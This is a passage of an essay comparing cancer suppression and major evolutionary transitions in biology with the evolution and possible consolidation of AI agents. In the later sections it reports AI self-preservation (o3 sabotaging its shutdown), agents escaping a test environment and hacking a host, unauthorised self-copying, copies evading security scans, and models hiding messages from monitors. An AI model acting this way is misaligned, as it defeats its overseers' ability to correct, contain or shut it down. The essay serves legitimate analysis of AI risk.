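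*Self-destruction* removes cells that repair has failed to fix. The protein p53 responds to DNA damage by halting cell division, which gives the cell time for repairs, or by triggering apoptosis, an orderly form of cell death. A cell that loses p53 loses both responses. The review *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* reports mutations in the p53 gene, *TP53*, in more than half of all cancers, though the share ranges from under 5 per cent in cervical cancer to 90 per cent in ovarian cancer.

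*Tissue structure* limits which cells can produce a lasting line of descendants. In the lining of the gut, long-lived stem cells sit at the bottom of tiny pits. Their daughter cells move up, absorb food for a few days and drop off. A mutation in one of these working cells usually disappears with it, so only the few stem cells can accumulate several mutations. Sheets of protein between tissues also block cells from moving out.

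*Immune surveillance* catches some of the rest. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells kill cells whose fragments look foreign or abnormal. This defence can backfire, because immune responses cause inflammation, which tumours often exploit to grow faster.

Several layers multiply each other's effect, provided that they fail independently. If each of four layers lets through one dangerous cell in 100, only one in 100 million gets past all of them. If a single mutation disables two layers together, there are only three separate obstacles, and one cell in a million gets through, a hundred times as many. The frequency of *TP53* mutations in cancer suggests that this kind of shared failure matters in practice. It would matter just as much for checks on AI instances.

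### Peto's paradox

If every cell carried the same risk, large animals should get far more cancer than small ones. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) illustrates this with cells that each have a one-in-a-million chance of turning malignant in a given period. An animal with *n* cells avoids cancer only if all of them stay healthy, so its risk is 1 − 0.999999<sup>*n*</sup>. The risk is 1 per cent for 10,000 cells, 63 per cent for a million and 95 per cent for three million, and people have tens of trillions of cells.

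In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto compared humans with mice. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long, but they don't get vastly more cancer. In a six-stage model of cancer, the difference in lifespan alone would multiply incidence at the end of life by 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million. This mismatch became known as Peto's paradox. Within a species, larger individuals do tend to get more cancer, as in taller people and larger dogs.

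Larger datasets have revealed a link between body size and cancer, although many biologists had come to describe Peto's paradox as the absence of one. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, recounts that early studies of 36 and then 191 mammal species found no correlation between body size and deaths from cancer. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) used 16,049 post-mortem examinations of animals from 292 species and found that malignant tumours become more common with body mass, though only after allowing for the length of pregnancy. The 2023 preprint put the increase at about 0.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in mass. On average, about 10 per cent of the mammals examined had a malignant tumour.

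*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 263 species from this dataset with a different statistical method and concluded that the paradox is false. In birds and mammals, the number of cancers rose with body mass to the power 0.126, so a species ten times as heavy as another would have 10<sup>0.126</sup> = 1.34 times as much cancer. An elephant weighs roughly 200,000 times as much as a mouse, and by the same formula would have less than five times as much cancer.

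Critics replied that this was far too little to resolve the paradox. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto asked why larger, longer-lived animals don't get enormously more cancer, and never claimed that size makes no difference. Simons argues that the increase in Butler's data, from about 2.5 to 7 per cent across the range of body sizes, is tiny compared with the predicted one. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that large birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth, so the two sides disagree largely about what counts as a paradox.

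The size of the trend is less certain than either side's figures suggest. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets with methods that take more account of small samples. In the largest dataset, malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals, but in another, larger mammals were slightly less likely to die of cancer. When the researchers shuffled the numbers of post-mortems among species but kept each species' cancer rate the same, the positive trend in mammals was statistically significant in only 42 of 50 runs. All the animals had lived in captivity, where diet, exercise and medical care differ from those in the wild. Still, even the steepest of these trends is far less than a rise in proportion to the number of cells, so a typical elephant cell must be much less likely to start a cancer than a typical mouse cell.

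### How do elephants manage it?

Elephants became the standard example because of the gene *TP53*. Humans inherit one copy from each parent, while African elephants have 19 additional versions in their genome. *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size* (Sulak, Fong and colleagues, 2016) linked the increase to the evolution of larger bodies and a stronger response to DNA damage. When their DNA is damaged, elephant cells destroy themselves more readily than ordinary human cells, which do so more readily than cells from people born with one faulty copy of *TP53*.

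It is less clear that the extra TP53 copies are the reason. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, found that the ancestor of all 19 had lost more than half its length before it multiplied. Fourteen of them now encode at most 88 of the original 390 amino acids, and the total number of copies is about what random duplication would produce. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that one of the shortened copies can still trigger cell death. But one working copy doesn't show that selection favoured the other 18, so the popular story that elephants evolved extra copies to resist cancer goes beyond the evidence.

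Elephants may have offset the cancer risk of having more cells without a dramatic innovation. In the multistage model, incidence depends on the rates of all *k* changes multiplied together. If *k* is 6, making each change 2.15 times rarer reduces incidence about 99-fold (2.15<sup>6</sup>), which nearly cancels out having 100 times as many cells. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites a similar calculation, in which an elephant with 100 times a human's cell mass needs a mutation rate 2.17 times lower. The same review reports cancer mortality of about 5 per cent among 644 captive elephants, compared with up to 25 per cent in humans. In other studies of Asian elephants, figures for malignant tumours range from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent, so it is still unclear how well protected elephants are.

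### Protection that lasts long enough

Natural selection improves a defence only if the improvement leads to more surviving offspring. In a six-stage model, the total risk of cancer up to a given age rises as the sixth power of age, so the risk up to 40 is only 1/64 of the risk up to 80. A mutation that prevented every cancer after 40 would save many lives, but it would do little to increase the number of children its carriers had. Dujon and colleagues therefore expect selection for cancer suppression to weaken as animals age.

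Defences also use up resources that could go towards growth and reproduction. A body has to replace the cells that destroy themselves, and if it restricted cell division too tightly, its wounds wouldn't heal. Animals with long pregnancies for their size tend to get less cancer, and Compton and colleagues suggest that they may put more resources into controlling cell growth. This hypothesis fits the idea of a trade-off. Aktipis and her co-authors report that more than 380 post-mortems on laboratory naked mole rats, which are small burrowing rodents, found no malignant tumours. Much better protection is therefore possible in at least one mammal, and the resources it uses may be one reason others lack it.

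Animals also get cancer before old age. In the 2023 preprint, most animals with tumours had died before reaching the average lifespan for their species. Some of those tumours were benign, and many of the animals may already have bred, but others must have had fewer offspring because of cancer. Selection has reduced the danger during the breeding years without removing it. A lineage can continue even if its defences against cancer sometimes fail, or fail late in life.

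### Selfish genes

Defectors that travel in eggs or sperm can outlive the body, unlike most cancers. *Selfish genetic elements* are stretches of DNA that increase their own share of the next generation at the expense of other genes in the same organism. They can do this without causing cancer or any visible disease. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes them as widespread across the tree of life, though biologists once considered them oddities.

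A gene normally has a 50 per cent chance of passing to each offspring. Suppose a selfish version disables sperm that lack it, so that it reaches 90 per cent of a male's offspring, but the loss of sperm reduces his number of offspring from 10 to 6. The selfish version reaches 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 offspring on average, compared with 5 for a version that does not disable sperm. It therefore spreads even though the male has lost 40 per cent of his offspring. Each of his other genes now reaches an average of only 0.5 × 6 = 3 offspring instead of 5.

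A mutation elsewhere in the genome that disabled the selfish gene would bring the male's offspring back up to 10, and 5 of them would inherit the mutation instead of 3. Almost every gene in the body would gain in the same way. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh called this a "parliament of genes", in which each member looks after its own interests but the majority combines against any member that harms the rest. The majority consists of the places in the genome where a mutation that suppresses the selfish gene would be favoured, which far outnumber the places where it would not. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* uses the idea to address the puzzle of why organisms mostly behave as if they were maximising their own reproductive success even though selfish elements are common.

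This majority doesn't always win. *Ancient gene drives* explains that most genes of this kind should either spread quickly through the whole population or disappear once suppressors evolve, but that some have persisted at a stable frequency, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Suppression can also hide a conflict without ending it, so an organism can seem free of internal conflict only because its defences are working. For example, cells use small RNA molecules to silence DNA sequences that copy themselves around the genome. When two populations interbreed, some offspring inherit a selfish element without its suppressor, and *Selfish genetic elements* notes that the element's effects then often become visible.

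### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers have outlived the animal in which they began by spreading to others. Dogs can catch a tumour through mating, when living cancer cells pass from one dog to another. Genetically, these tumours match one another more closely than they match the dogs that carry them, because they all descend from the cells of a single animal that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread facial tumours by biting each other. Observers first recorded the disease in 1996, and researchers later identified a second contagious cancer in devils, with a separate origin. Clams, mussels and cockles also catch cancers, probably from cells drifting in seawater.

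Transmissible cancers are rare because a tumour cell needs both a way into a new host and a way to survive there. Most tumours have no regular route from one animal to another. When tumour cells do reach a new host, its immune system usually attacks them as it would an unmatched organ transplant. Tasmanian devil tumour cells partly avoid this attack by displaying fewer of the surface molecules that mark them as foreign.

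The dog cancer has in effect partly reversed a major transition, because a line of body cells now passes from dog to dog as a parasite. But it still needs dogs, so it has not regained the independence of a free-living microbe. If it killed dogs too quickly, it would lose its chances to spread.

Cells in ordinary cancers may begin to form groups of their own. *Principles of cooperation across systems* proposes that cells in advanced tumours can start to cooperate again, for the tumour's benefit instead of the body's. Some might make growth signals that their neighbours can use, while others keep the ability to divide indefinitely. This is still a hypothesis, and a tumour that kills its host has little time to evolve organisation.

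## Does natural selection act on AI systems as it did in these transitions?

Multicellular bodies evolved from single cells through natural selection, which still favours cancers within them. Neither process is much of a guide to AI agents unless selection acts on AI systems in a similar way.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential success), and offspring must inherit the differences (heredity). Biologists generally assume that selection requires reproduction, although simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* suggest that it can act on things that never reproduce. None of the three conditions requires genes, so software can meet them.

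| Condition | Living things | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Organisms reproduce themselves | Companies and users copy the weights |
| Variation | Mostly random mutation | Mostly deliberate changes, such as retraining or new instructions |
| Heredity | Genes, usually from one or two parents | Weights, instructions, memories and tools, from any number of sources |
| Differential success | Survival and number of offspring | Developers' tests and customers' choices |

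AI systems can meet all four conditions, but don't always. Suppose the insurer's thousand instances start with identical weights and instructions, and each loses its notes when a claim closes. The instances then have no differences to pass on. If the insurer copied the one with the best record, the copies would do no better than the rest, because that record was only luck. But if the insurer saved that instance's notes and gave them to the next thousand, the new instances would inherit those notes and selection could begin.

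Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to examine the whole system around a model. Regulators would check whether the system can create new instances by itself, keep changes, generate variants and act on the outside world, and whether it faces selection pressures.

### The case for evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* that AI may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense. The abstract of their paper, *Evolvable AI*, contrasts two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favors systems that are good at spreading.

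Breeding AI systems is already common. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists examples including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve a language model's instructions through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

Müller and his co-authors think that some newer methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests it. Because the agents write code, successful changes can also make the system better at producing further changes.

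Unlike genetic inheritance, inheritance in AI can pass on what was learned. A violinist's children have to learn the violin from scratch because her practice doesn't change the genes in her eggs. A developer can write what a model has learned into its weights, and every later copy starts with it. Developers can also attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, to other copies of the same model. They can blend the weights of two models too, which engineers call merging even though it doesn't involve any agreement on goals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such borrowing to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages.

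Müller and his co-authors doubt that humans could keep control of systems that evolve this fast. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that any imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it. Suppose a million copies of a program are multiplying on the internet, and 100 can hide from a security scan that deletes 99 per cent of the rest. The first scan leaves those 100 and about 10,000 others, so hidden copies make up 1 per cent of the survivors. If all the survivors multiply at the same rate and pass on their traits, hidden copies will make up half the survivors after the second scan and 99 per cent after the third.

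AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Cow breeders don't have this problem, because giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape.

Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which AI replaces humans or at least dominates them. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper bases this warning on growing complexity, new forms of heredity, and teams of agents starting to function as higher-level units. It also names two thresholds AI has yet to cross, since humans still maintain the systems and deployment policies limit open-ended evolution.

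Of these signs, only the teams are relevant to consolidation among AIs, and they are still far from being organisms. A developer can take an agent out of one team and copy it into another, whereas a honeybee can't breed without its colony.

### Breeding or running wild?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already challenged an earlier version of this argument, made by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argued that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that it can meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Selection tends to produce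 selfishness when nobody is directing it, but otherwise the result depends on what the people directing it want. A military, for example, could breed AI systems to be lethal.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that some kinds of evolution are more Darwinian than others. In typical Darwinian evolution, small changes arise without foresight and pass from parents to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. Müller and his co-authors expect this borrowing to speed evolution up, while Boudry and Friederich think it means natural selection explains less of the result. Both could be right, since AI could change very quickly for reasons that have little to do with selection.

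Boudry applied the argument to *Evolvable AI* in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and *PNAS* published a shorter version in July 2026 as *Domesticated, not feral*. He points out that humans chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have offspring. Müller and his co-authors had objected that nobody controls breeding when anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of separate breeders. He thinks that because breeders want different things, AIs are less likely to all evolve the same selfish traits.

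His reply about intelligence is less convincing. He notes that chess programs now far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But he and Friederich had written that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was trained, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security holes. They acknowledge that evolution didn't cause this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour opens a path to the ecosystem scenario. The April paper had apparently said that no known agent could fully replicate itself. The two statements are compatible if full replication also requires an AI to obtain computing power and keep its copies running.

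The reply also argues that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders selected dogs this way for millennia without understanding genetics. He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on doing so. This overlooks selection before deployment, since a developer is more likely to release and build on a model that hides a fault during safety tests. Boudry and Friederich have a partial answer to this. They argue that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it.

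Readers commenting on Boudry's essay raised an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that agents can act outside their developer's control. For natural selection to take over, escaped agents would also have to copy themselves, with inherited differences that affected which copies lasted. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually run wild like this, and he supports banning self-replicating agents. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, whereas Müller and his co-authors fear a catastrophe.

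### Could humans and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed a different transition, in which AI joins with humans. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he considered what would happen if society ensured that each child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families would then pass on a combination of human and AI. If some combinations left more descendants than others, selection could act on the pair as a unit.

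Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *PNAS* in 2025. According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, they suggested that even an AI that never reproduces could act as a scaffold, as the reeds did for microbes in the pond. By influencing which people thrive, it might make selection on humans and AI together more likely. Rainey's 2026 article adds that the new part would come from inside the human lineage, because people made it. He calls such a transition autogenic and warns that people could miss it, since AI would at first look like just another tool.

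Making AI wouldn't guarantee that humans stayed in charge. Rainey suggests that humans could end up like mitochondria, which do essential work under the control of the cell's nucleus.

The length of human generations is a weak point in the family version. A generation lasts around 25 to 30 years, so selection would get only three or four rounds per century, and AI technology could change beyond recognition between them. Businesses could reproduce faster. Rainey imagines a firm whose routines, knowledge and training methods are stored in a portable AI. Copies of the AI could recruit new staff and set up similar firms, and competition would favour the combinations of firm and AI that did this most reliably.

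Szathmáry's warning and Rainey's proposal both concern major transitions involving AI, but neither predicts that AIs will unify. AI could replace humans and still be divided into thousands of rival lineages. If every family or firm formed its own unit with an AI, there could be as many units as families or firms. Consolidation among AIs is a separate prediction that requires AI agents to join one another, whatever happens to humans.

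### Cooperation among programs that copy themselves

Artificial-life experiments, in which simple programs copy themselves and compete, provide some evidence of how self-copying agents interact. In Tierra, a digital world built more than 30 years ago, some programs evolved into parasites, which saved effort by exploiting others. Hosts became resistant, and new parasites then evolved that exploited the first ones. Müller and his co-authors use such cases to argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating.

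A more recent experiment, *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), had a less gloomy result. It started with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes. In every round the programs ran in pairs, and each could read and rewrite the other's code. A program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's. Programs that could do this emerged from the random strings without anyone supplying one.

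Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used one unit per instruction. The program with more energy tended to run faster. Programs could also steal energy, but they lost a fifth of what they took. An efficient program needs about 11 units to copy itself. If each theft takes 10 units, a program's energy changes over a round as follows.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
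| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

Stealing brings a program 8 extra units whatever its partner does, but programs that steal from each other end up with less than programs that leave each other alone. Stealing became rare in most of the experiments, although thieves would normally be expected to win when partners are random and programs have no memory of past encounters. Even when Jha and colleagues made theft easier to evolve, thieves averaged only 8 to 31 per cent of the population, depending on how much each theft took.

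Thieves did badly partly because they drained the energy they needed to copy themselves. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves, ran faster in later rounds and could overwrite a thief before it finished. The timing of reproduction also mattered. In a simplified model, thieves took over when reproduction depended on a program's energy after an encounter, but cooperators won when it depended on energy before the encounter.

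Cooperation was less robust when some places received more energy than others. Under those conditions, populations stayed simple and low in energy if programs were paired at random, but complex cooperators evolved if programs met only their neighbours. Neighbours were often close copies, so this fits the biological evidence that relatedness helps cooperation.

These programs cooperated only in the sense that they didn't steal. They still erased their partners' code to reproduce, and no pair began to reproduce as a single unit. So the experiment is evidence that separate agents can evolve restraint, at least when they are tiny programs with full access to each other's code, but not that they would consolidate.

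### When designers choose the groups

Natural selection determined which cells stayed together. AI agents usually work together because a developer or customer grouped them, and that person can regroup them the next day. As long as people decide how agents are grouped, the history of cells doesn't support a prediction that agents will unify on their own.

Biology can still help predict how agents will behave in the groups that designers form. Suppose a developer runs 100 teams of ten agents and gives each agent slightly different instructions. If the developer copies the ten best teams whole, agents that sacrifice their own scores to help their teammates can spread. If the developer instead picks the 100 best individual agents and shuffles them into new teams, agents that take computing time from their teammates may spread. The Price equation describes both cases, with the developer's choices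 in place of births and deaths.

Designers can also combine agents that natural selection would be unlikely to unite. In an afternoon, a company could connect models from two rival developers that share no ancestry and don't depend on each other. It would do so to save money, improve performance or gain control, much as a manager decides which activities belong inside a firm.

This would change if AI systems gained control of their own copying. Blind selection might then determine which groups lasted, and the biological causes would matter more. But Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent systems might plan their own successors, and then their evolution would be no more blind than selective breeding by humans.

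## Would copies of one AI form a superorganism?

Some writers expect competition to unify AI agents even if nobody intends it. Shulman (2010) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which concerns brain emulations, hypothetical software copies of particular people's minds that could do the same work as those people. Shulman argues that emulations copied from one person would tend to form self-sacrificing groups, or superorganisms, and that these would outcompete everyone else.

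In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared the result to insect colonies and multicellular bodies. Anyone with the hardware can copy a trained model as easily as an emulation. But an emulation starts with a human's wish to stay alive, while a model's dispositions come from training, which affects how much of the argument applies to models.

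### What a group gains from deletion

People work better at some times than at others. Shulman imagines saving an emulation when it is rested and interested, and starting a fresh copy from that file for each short task. When the copy finishes, the group deletes it and gives its computing power to another. He thinks this could increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save a new file once a copy had learned the background, and start further copies from that file.

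A group could also gain from experiments, and Shulman considers this second gain more important because it accumulates. The group could teach a million copies of one mind in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would do harm, so the group would need to delete the failures and reuse their hardware.

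An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape all this. Shulman thinks some people's emulations would accept it. They might believe that they survive in any sufficiently similar mind, so being replaced by last night's copy would be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other emulations might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might.

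*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* illustrates this attitude with a thought experiment. An organisation running a hundred identical copies of you is short of money. The choice is between shutting down 99 copies and taking a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. Both options leave one copy on average, but the author prefers the first. Someone who agrees cares much more about keeping at least one copy than about how many there are, so they would find most deletions easy to accept.

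Owners of trained models already get much of the gain from deleting instances, and they get the same savings whether or not the instances are willing. A language model doesn't get tired, each new conversation starts from the same weights, and companies end conversations without asking the model. Willingness would matter if instances could resist deletion well enough to make it costly. Experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown suggest that this is possible.

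### Competition at subsistence

As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody has a reason to copy it, so copies multiply until wages only just cover the rent. Suppose an emulation earns $1 an hour and its hardware also rents for $1 an hour. A superorganism that gets 10 per cent more work from the same hardware earns $1.10, so it can afford more copies. If demand from those copies pushes the rent up to $1.05, ordinary emulations can no longer pay it and stop running. Because nobody has savings, a modest advantage is enough for superorganisms to take over the market.

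A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects that countries without a ban would grow faster. He thinks emulations could make an economy double in size within weeks. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every two weeks while the other doubled every four, the first would be 32 times as large as the second after 20 weeks.

AI models compete for computing power, but at present their owners collect the earnings and pay for the computing. Owners would probably choose a model that accepted deletion over one that resisted it. They would have no similar reason to choose a model devoted to its copies, since it might put the copies' aims before the owner's. Owners therefore select models much as breeders select animals, and this favours obedience. Selection would favour a superorganism only if groups of AIs controlled their own resources, as Shulman's emulations do.

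Shulman's argument about war also depends on who is in control. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For self-concerned individuals, this means a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, it is no worse than the deletion that happens every day, and the survivors can use the spoils to build new hardware. Regrowing from 10 per cent to full size would take just over three doublings, or about seven weeks if the population doubles every two weeks. That may be optimistic, since retaliation would also destroy factories. A state that ran on AI models would be as indifferent to losses only if the AIs made the decision, because its human citizens would still have their own lives to lose.

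### The saved state as a bottleneck

Copies that start out identical have different experiences, and their values may drift apart. Shulman proposes that members of a superorganism agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. Suppose an instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting change in its goals during each hour of work. After 2,000 hours without a reset, about 180 of a thousand instances will have changed. If a fresh copy replaces each instance every hour, there will usually be no changed instances at any given time, and any that appear will be gone within the hour.

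The saved state therefore plays the same role as the bottleneck in an animal's life cycle, the single cell from which each body grows. It also separates reproduction from other work, as animals do, because the working copies leave no descendants. It is stricter than an egg in one respect, because a mutation in an egg can spread to every cell of the next body, while nothing that happens to a working copy changes the file.

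However, a flaw in the original file will be in every copy. Natural selection removes bad mutations from a species because the bodies that carry them do worse, but it can't do this for a single superorganism with no rivals, so the founders would have to get the file right. Shulman suggests testing copies exhaustively, tempting them to be disloyal in staged situations, and examining their software directly.

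Resetting is easy to apply to trained models because their weights are already saved in a file. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They point out that exact storage doesn't prevent drift, because a mind can change its goals by correctly processing new information. Constantly resetting every system would prevent such changes but leave the systems too ignorant to act competently.

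As a compromise, they suggest resetting systems often if the tasks need little background, and having less-informed copies supervise those that must learn more. For an important decision, an institution could start several fresh copies, brief each differently and compare their answers. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. A vote won't help if something in the briefings misleads all the copies in the same way.

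Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. In the extreme case, it might have to ban philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress. An institution that already dominated the world might be able to accept those limits, but a superorganism with rivals needs to keep learning. Shulman's argument depends on copies being both stable and inventive, and resetting them makes it harder for them to be both.

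### Treaties between superorganisms

Several superorganisms with different values could survive the competition, and Shulman proposes a way for them to enforce agreements. Suppose two states distrust each other, and copies from a different superorganism run each government. Both states want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants the other's inspectors to learn its military secrets. Monitoring teams with members from both superorganisms could solve this problem in four steps.

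1. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all members can check what its sensors report.
2. Each member has its own way of alerting the outside world to a violation, so neither side can silence the other.
3. Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
4. The team regularly returns to its saved state and forgets what it saw, so neither side can use the information to plan an attack.

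If enough superorganisms joined, the teams could monitor the whole world and the coalition would be a singleton. Bostrom's definition allows its members to keep their different values. Shulman thinks they would have a strong motive to join. Without a treaty, any group that fell behind might be unable to pay for its existence, so every group would have to risk changes to its members' minds that raised output but might cause insanity or alter their values.

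Joint teams don't depend on anything unique to human minds, and AI models could staff them. But each side would have to know that the program running on the shared computer was the one it had approved, and that its own copies were loyal.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about emulations since 1994, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that most of them require shared values. Agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. This objection applies to AI as much as to emulations, since two AI instances with a common goal can each send an assessor to the same flooded house. Shared weights may still help with coordination in other ways. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* suggests that models with similar internal concepts might more easily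 settle on the same plan or hide messages that only they can read.

Hanson thinks contracts and property rights could achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy will start with certain resources and die when it can no longer pay. Farmers have long faced starvation on similar terms. An economy of emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other minds from stealing, and applying them among copies of one mind would cost little.

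This objection is strong where courts can enforce the agreement, since a copy that has run out of money has a strong reason to break it. It is weaker between states, as in Shulman's examples of war and treaties. Whether it applies to AI models depends on the law and on who controls them. As long as a company owns all the instances, it can decide when each one stops without a contract.

A further problem is that values may be inseparable from the rest of a mind. Hanson reads Shulman as treating values as something like a small file that a large mind can easily copy into all its parts. If values are mixed in with skills and habits, parts that adapt to different work may also come to want different things, and those differences could be hard to find and correct. Finnveden and colleagues say that human values do seem to be spread across many heuristics and intuitions, but they leave open whether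 AGI would be the same or could have an explicit utility function. Present language models have no separate file of values, so the objection applies to them, but it might not apply to a future design. Resetting a copy avoids the problem by restoring the whole mind, but it also erases whatever the copy had learned.

A group made up of copies of one AI could innovate more slowly. Hanson argues that if a single central emulation allows only short-lived copies of itself, the group will lose the benefits of specialisation. Suppose that one mind scores 8 at both settling claims and detecting fraud, while one specialist scores 10 at settling claims and 4 at detecting fraud, and another scores the reverse. The generalist has the higher average, but the two specialists would score 20 in total if each did the task it was best at, compared with 16 for two generalists. Hanson says there may be no easy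 way to merge the specialists into one mind that has both skills.

That difficulty is greater for human minds than for AI models. Nobody knows how to combine two people's years of experience, but a developer can train one model on records from many jobs, or attach different adapters to the same weights. Each round of training still produces a new saved state, and if skills and values are mixed together, the developer has to test again whether the new model still has the old goals. A superorganism of AI models might therefore innovate faster than one of emulations, though testing would reduce the gain.

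The objection that depends most on human nature is that greater loyalty involves trade-offs. Hanson points out that genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to loyal teams. If there were an easy way to make people still more loyal, it might already have evolved, so he expects further loyalty to reduce something else, such as mental agility. Human evolution did not shape AI models, so we can't use it to estimate what they would lose by being loyal.

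Finally, Hanson disputes the scale of Shulman's conclusion. In species and in human organisations, successful systems share values closely at small scales but much less at larger ones. For example, the parts of one brain are more united than a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. Hanson expects intensively trained copies of one emulation to do all the work in some range of jobs and, as a result, to coordinate a little better. He thinks this would, at most, make the units that share values somewhat larger than today's.

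This objection applies to AI too. Shulman explains why a superorganism might beat self-concerned individuals, but not why it should beat another superorganism that uses the same methods. Competition alone could leave many superorganisms. Shulman's joint teams offer another route to a single world order, which Hanson's reply doesn't discuss. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) also rejects the idea of a single giant AI mind, and appeals to earlier evolutionary transitions. Those transitions are weak evidence either way as long as people decide how AI agents are grouped.

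### Why identical copies can want different things

Copies of one mind may not share aims even on the day they are made. Finnveden and his co-authors note that human goals are partly about oneself, so two copies of the same brain could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Suppose an emulation, A, is about to make two copies, B and C, and B will be able to give up one unit of something it values so that C gains three. If A cares equally about both future copies, it wants B to help. But once B exists, it may care only about itself and its own future copies, in which case it will refuse. Shulman concludes that even a self-concerned A has reason to modify its mind before copying it, so that B and C will care about each other.

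Copies of one AI can have identical weights and still pursue different ends, because a goal such as "finish my task" refers to a different task in each instance. Cells in a body don't have this problem. A skin cell has no wishes, and natural selection favoured genes that made cells help other cells with the same genes, as Hamilton's rule predicts. AI copies have no such history of selection unless developers have repeatedly selected whole groups of them.

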